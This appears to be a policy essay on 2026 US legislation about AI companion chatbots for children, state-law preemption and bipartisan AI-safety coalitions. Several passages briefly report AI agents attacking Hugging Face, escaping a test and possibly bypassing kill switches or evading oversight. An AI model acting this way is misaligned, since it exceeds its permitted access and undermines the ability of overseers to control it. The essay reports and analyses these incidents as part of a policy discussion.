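The bill defines an AI companion as a chatbot designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. According to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026), companies could not offer one to anyone under 18. They would have to check users' ages with an identity document or with information the user had already given to a bank, an app store or the maker of the device's operating system. Chatbots would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that they aren't human, and they could not pose as doctors or therapists. Companies whose chatbots had sexually explicit conversations with children or pushed them towards self-harm could face criminal fines of $250,000 per offence.

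Senators narrowed the bill before approving it. According to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*, the original version would have required users of any AI chatbot to create an account and prove their age. It would also have criminalized merely offering a chatbot that posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors.

Under the narrower version, whether the ban covers a chatbot depends largely on what counts as a companion. Character.AI's invented friends clearly fit. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant that Adam Raine first used for homework, so OpenAI could argue that it never designed ChatGPT to simulate friendship. So the ban might not cover the product in one of the two best-known cases behind the bill, although the penalties for encouraging self-harm still could. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also complains that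 important definitions remain unclear, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*.

Most critics are more worried about the age checks. A company can't exclude children without checking adults too. If one companion user in ten were under 18, the company would have to collect proof of age from nine adults for every child it turned away, and hackers could steal that data. Senator Alex Padilla voted for the bill but wanted the age checks changed. Ambrose (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, goes further. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* argues that age verification and blanket bans have already failed to protect children on social media. She warns of a "moral panic" and prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Parental controls collect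 less data, but they depend on parents knowing which chatbots their children use.

U.S. Congress' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 cosponsors besides Hawley, 13 of them Democrats and six Republicans. The bill reached the full Senate on 11 May, but the Senate had not voted on it by early December, and a companion bill in the House was still in committee. If neither chamber acts before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce the bill again.

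### California and New York

Garcia had campaigned earlier in 2025 for California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, and the state legislature passed it a few days before she testified at the Senate hearing in Washington. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that October, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 243 allows companies to offer companion chatbots to children. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take measures to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, sponsored by Common Sense Media, that would have barred companies from offering children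 any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms.

States went further in 2026. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law in September requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. In October, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that bans 12 kinds of chatbot behaviour with minors from 1 January 2027. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* lists some, including claiming to have human emotions, encouraging a child to keep conversations secret, and flattery. The law doesn't define flattery, so a court may have to decide whether a chatbot that praises a child's essay has broken the law.

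### The groups

Common Sense Media does research and also lobbies. Its survey of teenagers gave legislators a number to quote, and it sent a witness to the September 2025 hearing. Its founder, Jim Steyer, called New York's law the strongest AI safety law for children in the country. But the group's *Protecting Kids in the AI Era* complains that Congress has not passed a single law to protect children from addictive social media after years of hearings.

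ParentsTogether is a national organisation of parents that campaigns for children's safety online. In September 2025 it published tests of Character.AI with the Heat Initiative, another child-safety group. Adult researchers posing as children talked to the chatbots for 50 hours and recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. The tests are good evidence that the chatbots could produce harmful responses to accounts registered to children. They don't show how often real children had such conversations, because the researchers were looking for harmful interactions.

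The Institute for Family Studies is a conservative research group that studies marriage and family life. It is one of nine organisations on the policy council of the Alliance for a Better Future. The Alliance was set up in March 2026 and also includes the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the American Principles Project. According to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, the Alliance said at its launch that it planned to spend "at least eight figures" ($10 million or more) that year on advertising and public education.

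The Alliance also released a poll of voters by OnMessage Public Strategies, in which 83% were concerned about the development of AI and 81% supported government guardrails to protect consumers and children. The 81% figure combines protecting consumers with protecting children. The Daily Signal doesn't give the wording of the questions, so readers can't tell whether the questions mentioned any drawbacks of regulation.

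In a third result, 77% preferred a candidate who protects minors to one who wants no restrictions on AI. Few real candidates would say they want no restrictions. Voters couldn't choose a candidate who would protect children but otherwise leave AI companies free, which is close to the White House's position.

### From chatbots to frontier AI

Advocates who connect these campaigns to frontier AI argue that in both cases companies release systems they can't reliably control. The evidence for this is better for some chatbots than for others. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people with suicidal thoughts to help, but acknowledged in August 2025 that this training can become less reliable in long conversations. If the Raines' allegations are true, ChatGPT did something its developer had tried to prevent. A companion chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to keep talking, however, may be doing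 what its developer intended. That is a reason to regulate the company, but it isn't evidence that the company can't control its chatbot.

The *AI Legislative Guide* from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that advises lawmakers, covers both child safety and the most powerful AI systems. It suggests that lawmakers talk about manipulative design when discussing children, and about companies that "grade their own homework" when discussing the most powerful systems. It also proposes mostly different laws for the two. For children, it proposes limits on human-like and addictive features. For powerful AI, it proposes testing before release, independent audits and protection for employees who report dangers.

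These differences are the main argument against the connection. An age limit keeps a child away from a chatbot, but OpenAI's agents had no user of any age when they broke into Hugging Face. Some other remedies would help with both problems:

| Remedy | Harm to children | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits and parental controls | Can keep children away from risky chatbots | No effect |
| Right to sue | Compensates families and gives companies a reason to prevent harm | May deter smaller accidents, but comes too late for a catastrophe |
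| Independent audits before release | Can test how a chatbot treats a simulated teenager over a long conversation | Can test for dangerous behaviour, but not for accidents before the audit |
| Incident reporting | Can reveal a pattern that one family couldn't see | Can warn other developers that agents have escaped a test |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Lets staff reveal risks to children that managers ignored | Lets staff reveal control failures that managers ignored |

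An advocate who wants child-safety work to help with frontier AI should put audits and incident reporting ahead of age limits. California's new audit law may be the most useful precedent because it subjects companies to outside review. But an auditor who can tell whether a chatbot flirts with minors may not know how to test whether an agent will evade oversight.

It is also unclear whether concern about children makes people more likely to support rules for frontier AI, because Seismic's ranking of messages didn't test whether one concern leads to another. Researchers could randomly assign parents to read about chatbot harm, loss of control, both or neither, then ask them to write to a senator about a specific frontier bill. The trial would need roughly 6,200 parents to reliably detect a five-point rise.

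Hawley and Blumenthal show that the same lawmakers can work on both problems. Two weeks after the hearing with the parents, they introduced a bill to make developers of the most advanced AI take part in a federal risk evaluation programme. However, they had already proposed licences for powerful AI in September 2023, before either family went to court, so their bill is not evidence that parents' testimony persuades senators to support frontier regulation.

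### Child protections in exchange for weaker rules

Few politicians want to vote against protecting children, so child-safety bills can also help pass measures that AI safety groups oppose. In June 2026 the White House and Senator Marsha Blackburn were negotiating a package that would override some state AI laws. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* reports that in return Congress could pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), along with bills on app stores and deepfakes. KOSA would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors.

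Whether this is a good deal depends on which state laws it would override. Blackburn's office said the federal package would override only state laws on the same subjects. In that case, California could keep SB 53, its law on frontier developers' safety plans. A broader version might override SB 53 in return for rules about social media, and parents who supported the package because of KOSA would then have helped weaken oversight of frontier AI.

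A useful test for such offers comes from Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, who says in The Daily Signal's *GOP faces last chance pre-midterms to protect kids online* that a federal law should override state laws only on matters where it provides protections of its own. He says his institute will oppose a law that goes further. The article also reports that Meta dropped its opposition to the package, partly because of the limits on state laws and partly because the app store bill could shift some liability to Google and Apple. Parents should find out what a company would gain from a child-safety bill it supports, even though the company may have good reasons to support it.

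Some conservative parents opposed the deal for other reasons. In *The Federal Internet Control Deal Disguised as “Protecting Kids”*, Conservative Ladies of America objected that age verification would create a surveillance system and that KOSA would replace parents' judgement with the government's. Campaigners can't assume that every parents' group wants the government to do more.

Bills can also get weaker without any trade. The House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June. Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, explains that the act requires platforms to have reasonable policies on a list of harms, instead of imposing KOSA's duty to prevent and mitigate them. The list also leaves out several mental health harms. The House did protect stricter state laws, which an earlier draft would have overridden.

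Casper (2026) reports in *Democratic Senators Oppose ‘Weak’ House Kids Online Safety Act* that Blumenthal and Senator Maria Cantwell still feared the House bill could block lawsuits against social media companies. The Senate's KOSA then stalled on 30 September, when Senator Rand Paul objected to passing it without a full vote. In November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to pass it, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. The version they endorsed would let states keep stronger protections.

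### When companies help write the rules

Cynthia Montoya's 13-year-old daughter, Juliana, died by suicide in 2023 after using Character.AI chatbots that, her mother says, sexually abused her. Montoya contacted Colorado lawmakers to help design a law. NPR reports that Sean Camacho, a sponsor of a chatbot bill, promised her a chance to comment, but that his office then went silent for weeks. The bill came out in February 2026 without her input. The nonprofit Healthier Colorado had worked on it, and an anonymous source told NPR that Google had worked with the nonprofit.

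The law exempts 12 categories of chatbot, including those inside search engines and those intended mainly for developers or researchers. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project argues that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all claim an exemption. The law also requires companies to take "technically feasible" measures to stop chatbots from producing sexual content for children. Montoya's lawyer, Laura Marquez-Garrett, objects that the companies will decide what is feasible.

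Camacho replies that the bill was meant for chatbots that groom children or talk them into self-harm, and that a search engine or an insurance company's assistant needs different treatment. That aim is reasonable, but exempting general-purpose assistants could leave out some of the cases that worry parents most. Adam Raine's parents, for example, say such an assistant harmed him.

Lawmakers, lawyers and campaigners told NPR that bills in at least ten states used similar language. States often copy one another, and several of these bills borrowed from SB 243, so the shared wording doesn't prove that one company wrote them all. But a Republican legislator in Colorado said anonymously that a Google lobbyist had asked them to sponsor the bill.

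Parents' groups sometimes work openly with AI companies. In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged their rival proposals for a California ballot measure on children and AI. Negotiating with a company can make a measure more likely to pass, but it can also let the company claim a respected group's support for a weak measure. Parents can better judge the agreement if the group publishes who paid for the campaign and what each side gave up.

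### Asking grieving parents to speak

Parents who testify have to describe the worst event of their lives to strangers, often several times, and may later see edited clips of their testimony in advertisements. The Alliance for a Better Future used parents' congressional testimony in its launch video. Some parents want their testimony used this way. Garcia told the BBC that she could see chatbots becoming a disaster for many other families.

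Other people can also get parents' stories wrong. The Daily Signal described Mandi Furniss, who appears in the Alliance's video, as a mother who lost her son to suicide. Fox News reported that she told senators her son became paranoid and homicidal after using chatbots and needed residential treatment. A mistake like this is painful for the family and makes it easy for a company's lawyers to cast doubt on the rest of the story.

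A campaign should let parents check how it describes their child, let them withdraw permission later, and tell them what the bill would and wouldn't do. A mother who wants to stop chatbots from grooming children has not agreed to represent a campaign against superintelligence, and an advocate who wants her to speak about both should ask her first. Montoya's experience in Colorado suggests that families also want a say in the text of the bill.

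### What parents can use

Furniss says in the launch video that no parent should have to "fight a machine for the mind of their child". A parent who hears only that line won't know what to do next. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people who hear a frightening message deal with the danger if they think they can, and avoid the subject if they think they can't. A 2015 review by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, covering more than 27,000 people, found that frightening messages were more effective when they also told people they could do something about the danger. Most of that research was about other subjects, such as health.

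Parents can use New York's list of banned behaviours even where the law doesn't apply. They can ask whether a chatbot has claimed to be a real person, told their child to keep a secret or discouraged the child from talking to an adult. These questions are more useful than a general warning about AI, and parents can ask them without suggesting that using a chatbot for homework is dangerous. Advocates should also avoid implying that more careful parents would have prevented the deaths. Hawley says the parents who testified were all engaged in their children's lives.

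At a school meeting in the United States, an advocate might say:

> Some families say that chatbots encouraged their children to hurt themselves. One company has settled several of these cases, and another denies responsibility. You could ask your child tonight which chatbots they use and whether one has ever told them to keep a secret. If you think your child may be in danger, you can call or text 988. If you want a federal law, you can ask your senators to hold a vote on the GUARD Act, S. 3062. It would ban companion chatbots for children and require adults who use them to prove their age. It wouldn't make the most powerful AI systems safe. If those worry you too, you can ask your senators to require independent tests of them.

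This message gives parents something to do at home and something to ask of Congress. It also mentions the larger risk without claiming that a ban on companion chatbots would solve it. Parents who care only about companion chatbots can leave the larger risk aside.

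## Building coalitions across party lines

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Parents' groups, state legislators, technology workers and AI safety groups opposed this provision and defeated it, along with many conservatives who agreed with them about little else. Some of the same people have since tried to agree on a federal law and found it much harder.

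### The 99–1 vote

Under the House bill, no state could "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", other AI systems or automated decision systems. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* announced that 260 state legislators from both parties had signed an open letter against this ban. More than 30 California legislators had already warned that it threatened public safety and state sovereignty, according to *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). The public safety argument appeals to people who want more regulation, and the state sovereignty argument to people who distrust Washington.

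Opponents on the left were mainly concerned about corporate power. The Hill reported on a letter from technology workers, artists, academics and civil society groups, who argued that even a company that deliberately designed a harmful algorithm would be unaccountable to lawmakers and the public. Public Citizen called the provision a "thinly veiled gift to Big Tech".

Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing their states' authority. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to keep state protections for children and for musicians whose voices AI can imitate. She negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Senator Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican who supported it. She then abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the provision.

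The Senate removed the ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Many opponents had argued that states passed AI laws because Congress hadn't set basic safeguards, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. But fewer senators agreed with them than the margin suggests. Once the deal with Blackburn had collapsed, Cruz himself voted to remove the ban, and only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. Senators who expected to lose had little to gain from going on record against their own governors.

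### Why a law is harder

Opposing the ban only required each group to prefer the status quo. A governor defending state authority didn't need to agree with Public Citizen about how states should use it.

Supporters of a law have to agree on one text. It must set out which companies it covers, who enforces it, whether victims can sue and what happens to state laws. Suppose three partners each have an 80% chance of accepting each of those four provisions. If their views are independent, the chance that all three accept the whole bill is

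0.8¹² ≈ 7%

The 80% figure is invented, and real partners can improve the odds by trading concessions. But if the same three partners want to stop a bill, they can do so for twelve different reasons without having to agree on any of them.

Procedure also favours a bill's opponents, who can stop it by winning at any one stage, because both chambers must pass the same text and the president must normally sign it.

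### Preemption without Congress

By November 2025, Republicans in Congress were looking for another bill to attach the ban to (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). One candidate was the annual defence bill, which few members want to vote against. Opponents again gave their own reasons, as the 43 faith leaders had in their November letter. House members argued in a letter published by Rep. Ross's office (2025) that a ban would wipe out state efforts to protect women and girls from harassment and abuse involving AI.

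Another letter, from Rep. Matsui's office (2025), opposed both the defence bill provision and an executive order the White House was considering. Congressional leaders dropped the provision, but President Trump signed the order on 11 December.

The order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. A coalition that can defeat a bill in Congress cannot stop an executive order that way. It has to win in court or get Congress to pass a law, which the president can veto.

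In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides laws such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. Colorado had already replaced that act in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped important safety and testing requirements.

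The administration also opposed a bill by a member of its own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and former Google sales manager, proposed requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia nevertheless defeated a sitting senator in a Republican primary that June and plans to reintroduce the bill.

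### From a freeze to a floor

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to write a federal law that both parties could accept. Their June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted certain state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

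Much of the old blocking coalition then opposed a bipartisan proposal. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, warned that technology companies would use its preemption clause to challenge state laws in court. The House Democrats' AI commission refused to support the draft and said many outside organisations agreed that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft. The act covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As introduced, it would stop states from putting new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce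 their general laws.

On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing this with "floor preemption", under which any state law more protective than the federal one would stay in force. For example, if the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, a state could require a report within five. This answers the state lawmakers' main complaint, although courts might have to decide which of two quite different laws is more protective.

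It also takes away much of what industry hoped to gain. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, wants one national set of AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. The group also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them.

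Conflicting requirements are a better argument for a single standard than that estimate. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, on states that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Such conflicts can be especially expensive for small companies. On the same panel, Fiefia suggested that Congress handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and that states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. His own bill covers frontier developers, but he says states have acted only because Congress hasn't.

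Trahan might proceed without her Republican partner, Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### One message or several

The organisations that fought preemption gave different reasons, each speaking for itself. A single group that wants supporters from both parties has to decide whether to vary its argument by audience. In June 2025 the Alliance for Secure AI ran different advertisements for different political audiences. ControlAI says it presents the same problem and makes the same request to every party.

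The best-known evidence for tailoring messages comes from Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's research on moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of values the audience already holds. In an experiment from *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), some participants read that people should protect nature from harm, and others read about pollution and the need to keep nature pure. Conservatives tend to care more than liberals about purity as a moral value, and the purity message largely eliminated the gap between their environmental attitudes.

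Most people don't appeal to their opponents' values without prompting. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and only 9% appealed to conservative values. When they asked conservatives to persuade liberals that English should be the official language, 8% appealed to liberal values. In further experiments, arguments reframed to fit the audience's values were usually more persuasive. For instance, conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans.

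Closing a party gap is a large effect, but participants answered right after reading, and the parties may not differ much on AI to begin with. In a 2025 Pew survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Reframing might still help with particular remedies on which the parties differ more, such as a new federal regulator. Even a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call small, would move the median conservative past about 8% of other conservatives. A group could test for an effect of that size with roughly 390 conservatives per message.

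Tailoring a message can backfire when it reaches the wrong people. The political scientists Eitan Hersh and Brian Schaffner tested this with candidates' promises in *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (2013). Voters rarely preferred a promise aimed at their own group to a general one, and those who saw a promise meant for another group penalised the candidate enough to cancel out the benefit of targeting. The penalty may be smaller for advocacy groups, since they aren't candidates and a warning about AI isn't a promise of favours. But anyone can take a screenshot of an online advertisement, and opponents have good reason to show versions aimed at different groups side by side.

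If people compare the advertisements a group shows to different audiences, the damage probably depends on how the advertisements differ. An advertisement about families and another about corporate power can both ask for independent audits, and someone who sees both learns only that there are two reasons for audits. But if the group promised conservatives that safety rules would help America beat China and promised progressives that the same rules would slow the race down, it would have misled somebody. The group can guard against this by publishing all its advertisements on one page.

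ControlAI's uniform message makes more sense for lawmakers, who talk to one another. It also forces the group to choose a request that members of every party could accept. However, it gives conservatives no specifically conservative reason to care, so the group relies on supporters to supply one.

### Two letters in one week

In September 2026, House members wrote two letters asking their leaders to act on AI. The letters show how a request can attract or exclude the other party.

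Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, drafted the first letter after current and former Anthropic researchers warned that AI could kill everyone. It urged Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, to bring the House back immediately and keep it in session until Congress had advanced "meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards". The draft predicted that future generations would find Congress's inaction "inexplicable, and unforgivable" (Solender, 2026, *Scoop*). Members of both parties had proposed such a step that week. But when Liccardo sent the letter on 16 September, all 107 signatories were Democrats (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*).

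The letter asked the Republican Speaker to cancel a recess seven weeks before an election, and Liccardo accused him of "shutting down Congress". Republicans who agreed about AI would have had to join a public attack on their own leader.

Rep. Lori Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led the second letter, which went to Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. It called recent incidents "warning shots" and asked the House to take up legislation on AI "oversight, security, and transparency". The ten signatories, listed by Trahan's office in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), include three Republicans: Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania.

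A bipartisan coalition's letter to House leaders focused on threats to critical infrastructure and the financial system. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, it also argued that Congress couldn't rely on companies' testing or on "self-selected public reporting", because OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The signatories pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills but didn't unite behind one, so a leader could have satisfied them by passing something minor.

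Neither letter worked. Johnson cancelled the last day of votes, and the House left a day early.

### The bipartisan bills and inquiries

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The main cross-party efforts on advanced AI stood as follows in early December, with Senator Sanders's bill included for comparison.

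| Effort | Who leads it | Aim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D), Obernolte (R) | Transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | A way for people to slow or shut down any AI system | Introduced, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Sara Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |
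| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | Voluntary standards for tracking AI agents | Introduced, not passed |
| Superintelligence ban | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | A permanent ban, and a pause on other advanced AI | Introduced, no Republican leading it |

The Stop Rogue AI Act is the least demanding for companies, and critics quoted in Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* call voluntary guidelines inadequate. The AI Kill Switch Act, which sounds stricter, applies to all AI systems, including many that nobody fears. For the most capable systems, the law would also need to test whether the switch still works when an agent tries to bypass it.

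Another attempt appeared to have more powerful backers. In September, Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating a safety bill with Cruz and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. People familiar with the talks said that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had largely motivated the bill, and they expected it within a week or so (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). In early December, Congress had three serious frontier proposals before it, none of which came from those talks.

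Investigations need less agreement than laws, because a subcommittee chairman can open one without finding a majority for any remedy. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican subcommittee chairman, called OpenAI's conduct in the Hugging Face incident "reckless" and sent Sam Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October. His inquiry can produce evidence for a later bill, but he will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

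Sanders is also trying to reach Republicans. In September he invited senators to a closed briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Republicans can attend a private briefing without endorsing a bill from Sanders, a socialist. Outside Congress, more than two dozen advocates from left and right, led by ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, a request they could support without agreeing on what the rules should be.

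### China, jobs and regulators

Like Trump, Johnson cites China as a reason not to regulate AI quickly. He told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate it in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. This argument is difficult for a coalition that includes people who want American AI to advance more slowly. An advocate can reply that a few audits wouldn't make the country lose its lead, but can't defend a pause that way.

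Concern about China also unites the parties. Johnson and Jeffries both want the defence bill to restrict exports of AI chips, and one proposal under discussion would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China. A Republican can support this to keep America ahead, and a safety advocate can support it because a larger lead might give companies time for testing. They can put off their disagreement about how to use that time, but a bill to slow AI development would expose it.

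Members of both parties also worry about jobs, and Hawley has worked with the Democratic senator Mark Warner on a bill to make companies report layoffs caused by AI. In August Casar led a letter that asked Johnson to hold hearings with AI company heads and warned of safety and security risks and millions of displaced workers (Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026). Combining safety and jobs may attract trade unions to an AI safety coalition. It may also put off free-market Republicans who would support safety tests but expect the hearings to lead to new protections for workers.

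Support for a law may also depend on who would enforce it. Johnson doubts that Congress can write one, and told CNN it was "obviously less qualified" than the people building AI, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. Pew found in 2025 that 54% of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. That is unusual for the party more sceptical of regulation, and probably has something to do with who was president. If so, support for a new regulator could shift from one party to the other when control of the White House does.

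On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, describes a letter in which Liccardo, Lieu, Obernolte and Franklin asked the department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria. A licensing law would give officials more power of this kind, so its supporters can reassure both parties by writing the criteria into the law and letting companies appeal to a court.

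Voters may distrust the lawmakers as well. The news site Sludge found that at least 105 members of Congress had reported that they or their close family held investments in AI or the companies that supply it. These investments don't determine how a member votes, and some of these members support stronger rules. But an advocate who tells voters that a bill has bipartisan sponsors should expect questions about the sponsors' investments.

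### Whether to join forces with data-centre opponents

Campaigns against data centres have large numbers of angry local voters from both parties, which AI safety groups lack. In a May 2026 Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, count 265,967 votes on local moratoriums in November, 77% of them for restrictions. If half of those voters were Republicans, more than half of the Republicans must have supported the restrictions, even if every other voter did. The article comes from an outlet that campaigns against the industry, but a majority that large is hard to explain with Democrats alone.

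In Congress, however, data centres divide the parties more than any other AI issue. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that uses members' votes and public statements to rate them from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

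ControlAI refuses to support moratoriums on data centres because, it says, they don't address the risk of extinction. The refusal also has a political advantage, since a Republican who wants data centres in their district can still support a ban on superintelligence. But ControlAI gives up the help of a local movement whose members already attend meetings and call their representatives.

Some advocates would dispute ControlAI's reason. Frontier AI needs enormous computing power, and IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of planned American data-centre capacity. Such delays might slow the training of new models. But companies could prioritise training over other uses or build abroad, and even a moratorium that slowed them would end without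 having made any model safer.

An alliance between AI safety advocates and opponents of data centres may not last once they win. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, links a surprise Democratic victory in southern New Jersey to anger at noisy, polluting data centres. A quieter data centre with its own power supply could satisfy those residents and still be used to train a dangerous model. The two movements can still cooperate on shared demands, such as making companies disclose what they are building, without pretending to have the same goal.

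### After the Democratic victory

The November election gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Some read the result as a mandate against the industry. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Casar promised to protect Americans from "AI billionaires" and that Senator Ed Markey joked about planting new forests to supply paper for subpoenas. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the result doesn't show how many voters were thinking about loss of control.

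The Annenberg survey showed earlier in 2026 that concern about AI still crosses party lines among voters. Some Republicans in Congress also have deeper fears about the technology. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked at the House roundtable in April whether the AI race might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to the record on Rep. Dave Min's website. But far fewer Republicans than Democrats have sponsored or cosponsored safety legislation, and Trump, whom most Republicans in Congress follow, has called the alarm about AI a hoax.

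Fitzpatrick, one of only three Republicans on the September letter, also lost his seat in the election. Newsweek's scorecard lists him among the "boosters" whom voters rejected, which illustrates how little a single score reveals about someone's view of AI safety. Voters who wanted to punish the industry may have made a bipartisan safety bill slightly harder to pass.

To keep the issue bipartisan, Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November with more than two dozen House members. The caucus plans to help write bills and advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions. Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker, has not ruled out a select committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues note that some incoming Democratic committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Such disputes can delay a bill even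 when one party controls both chambers.

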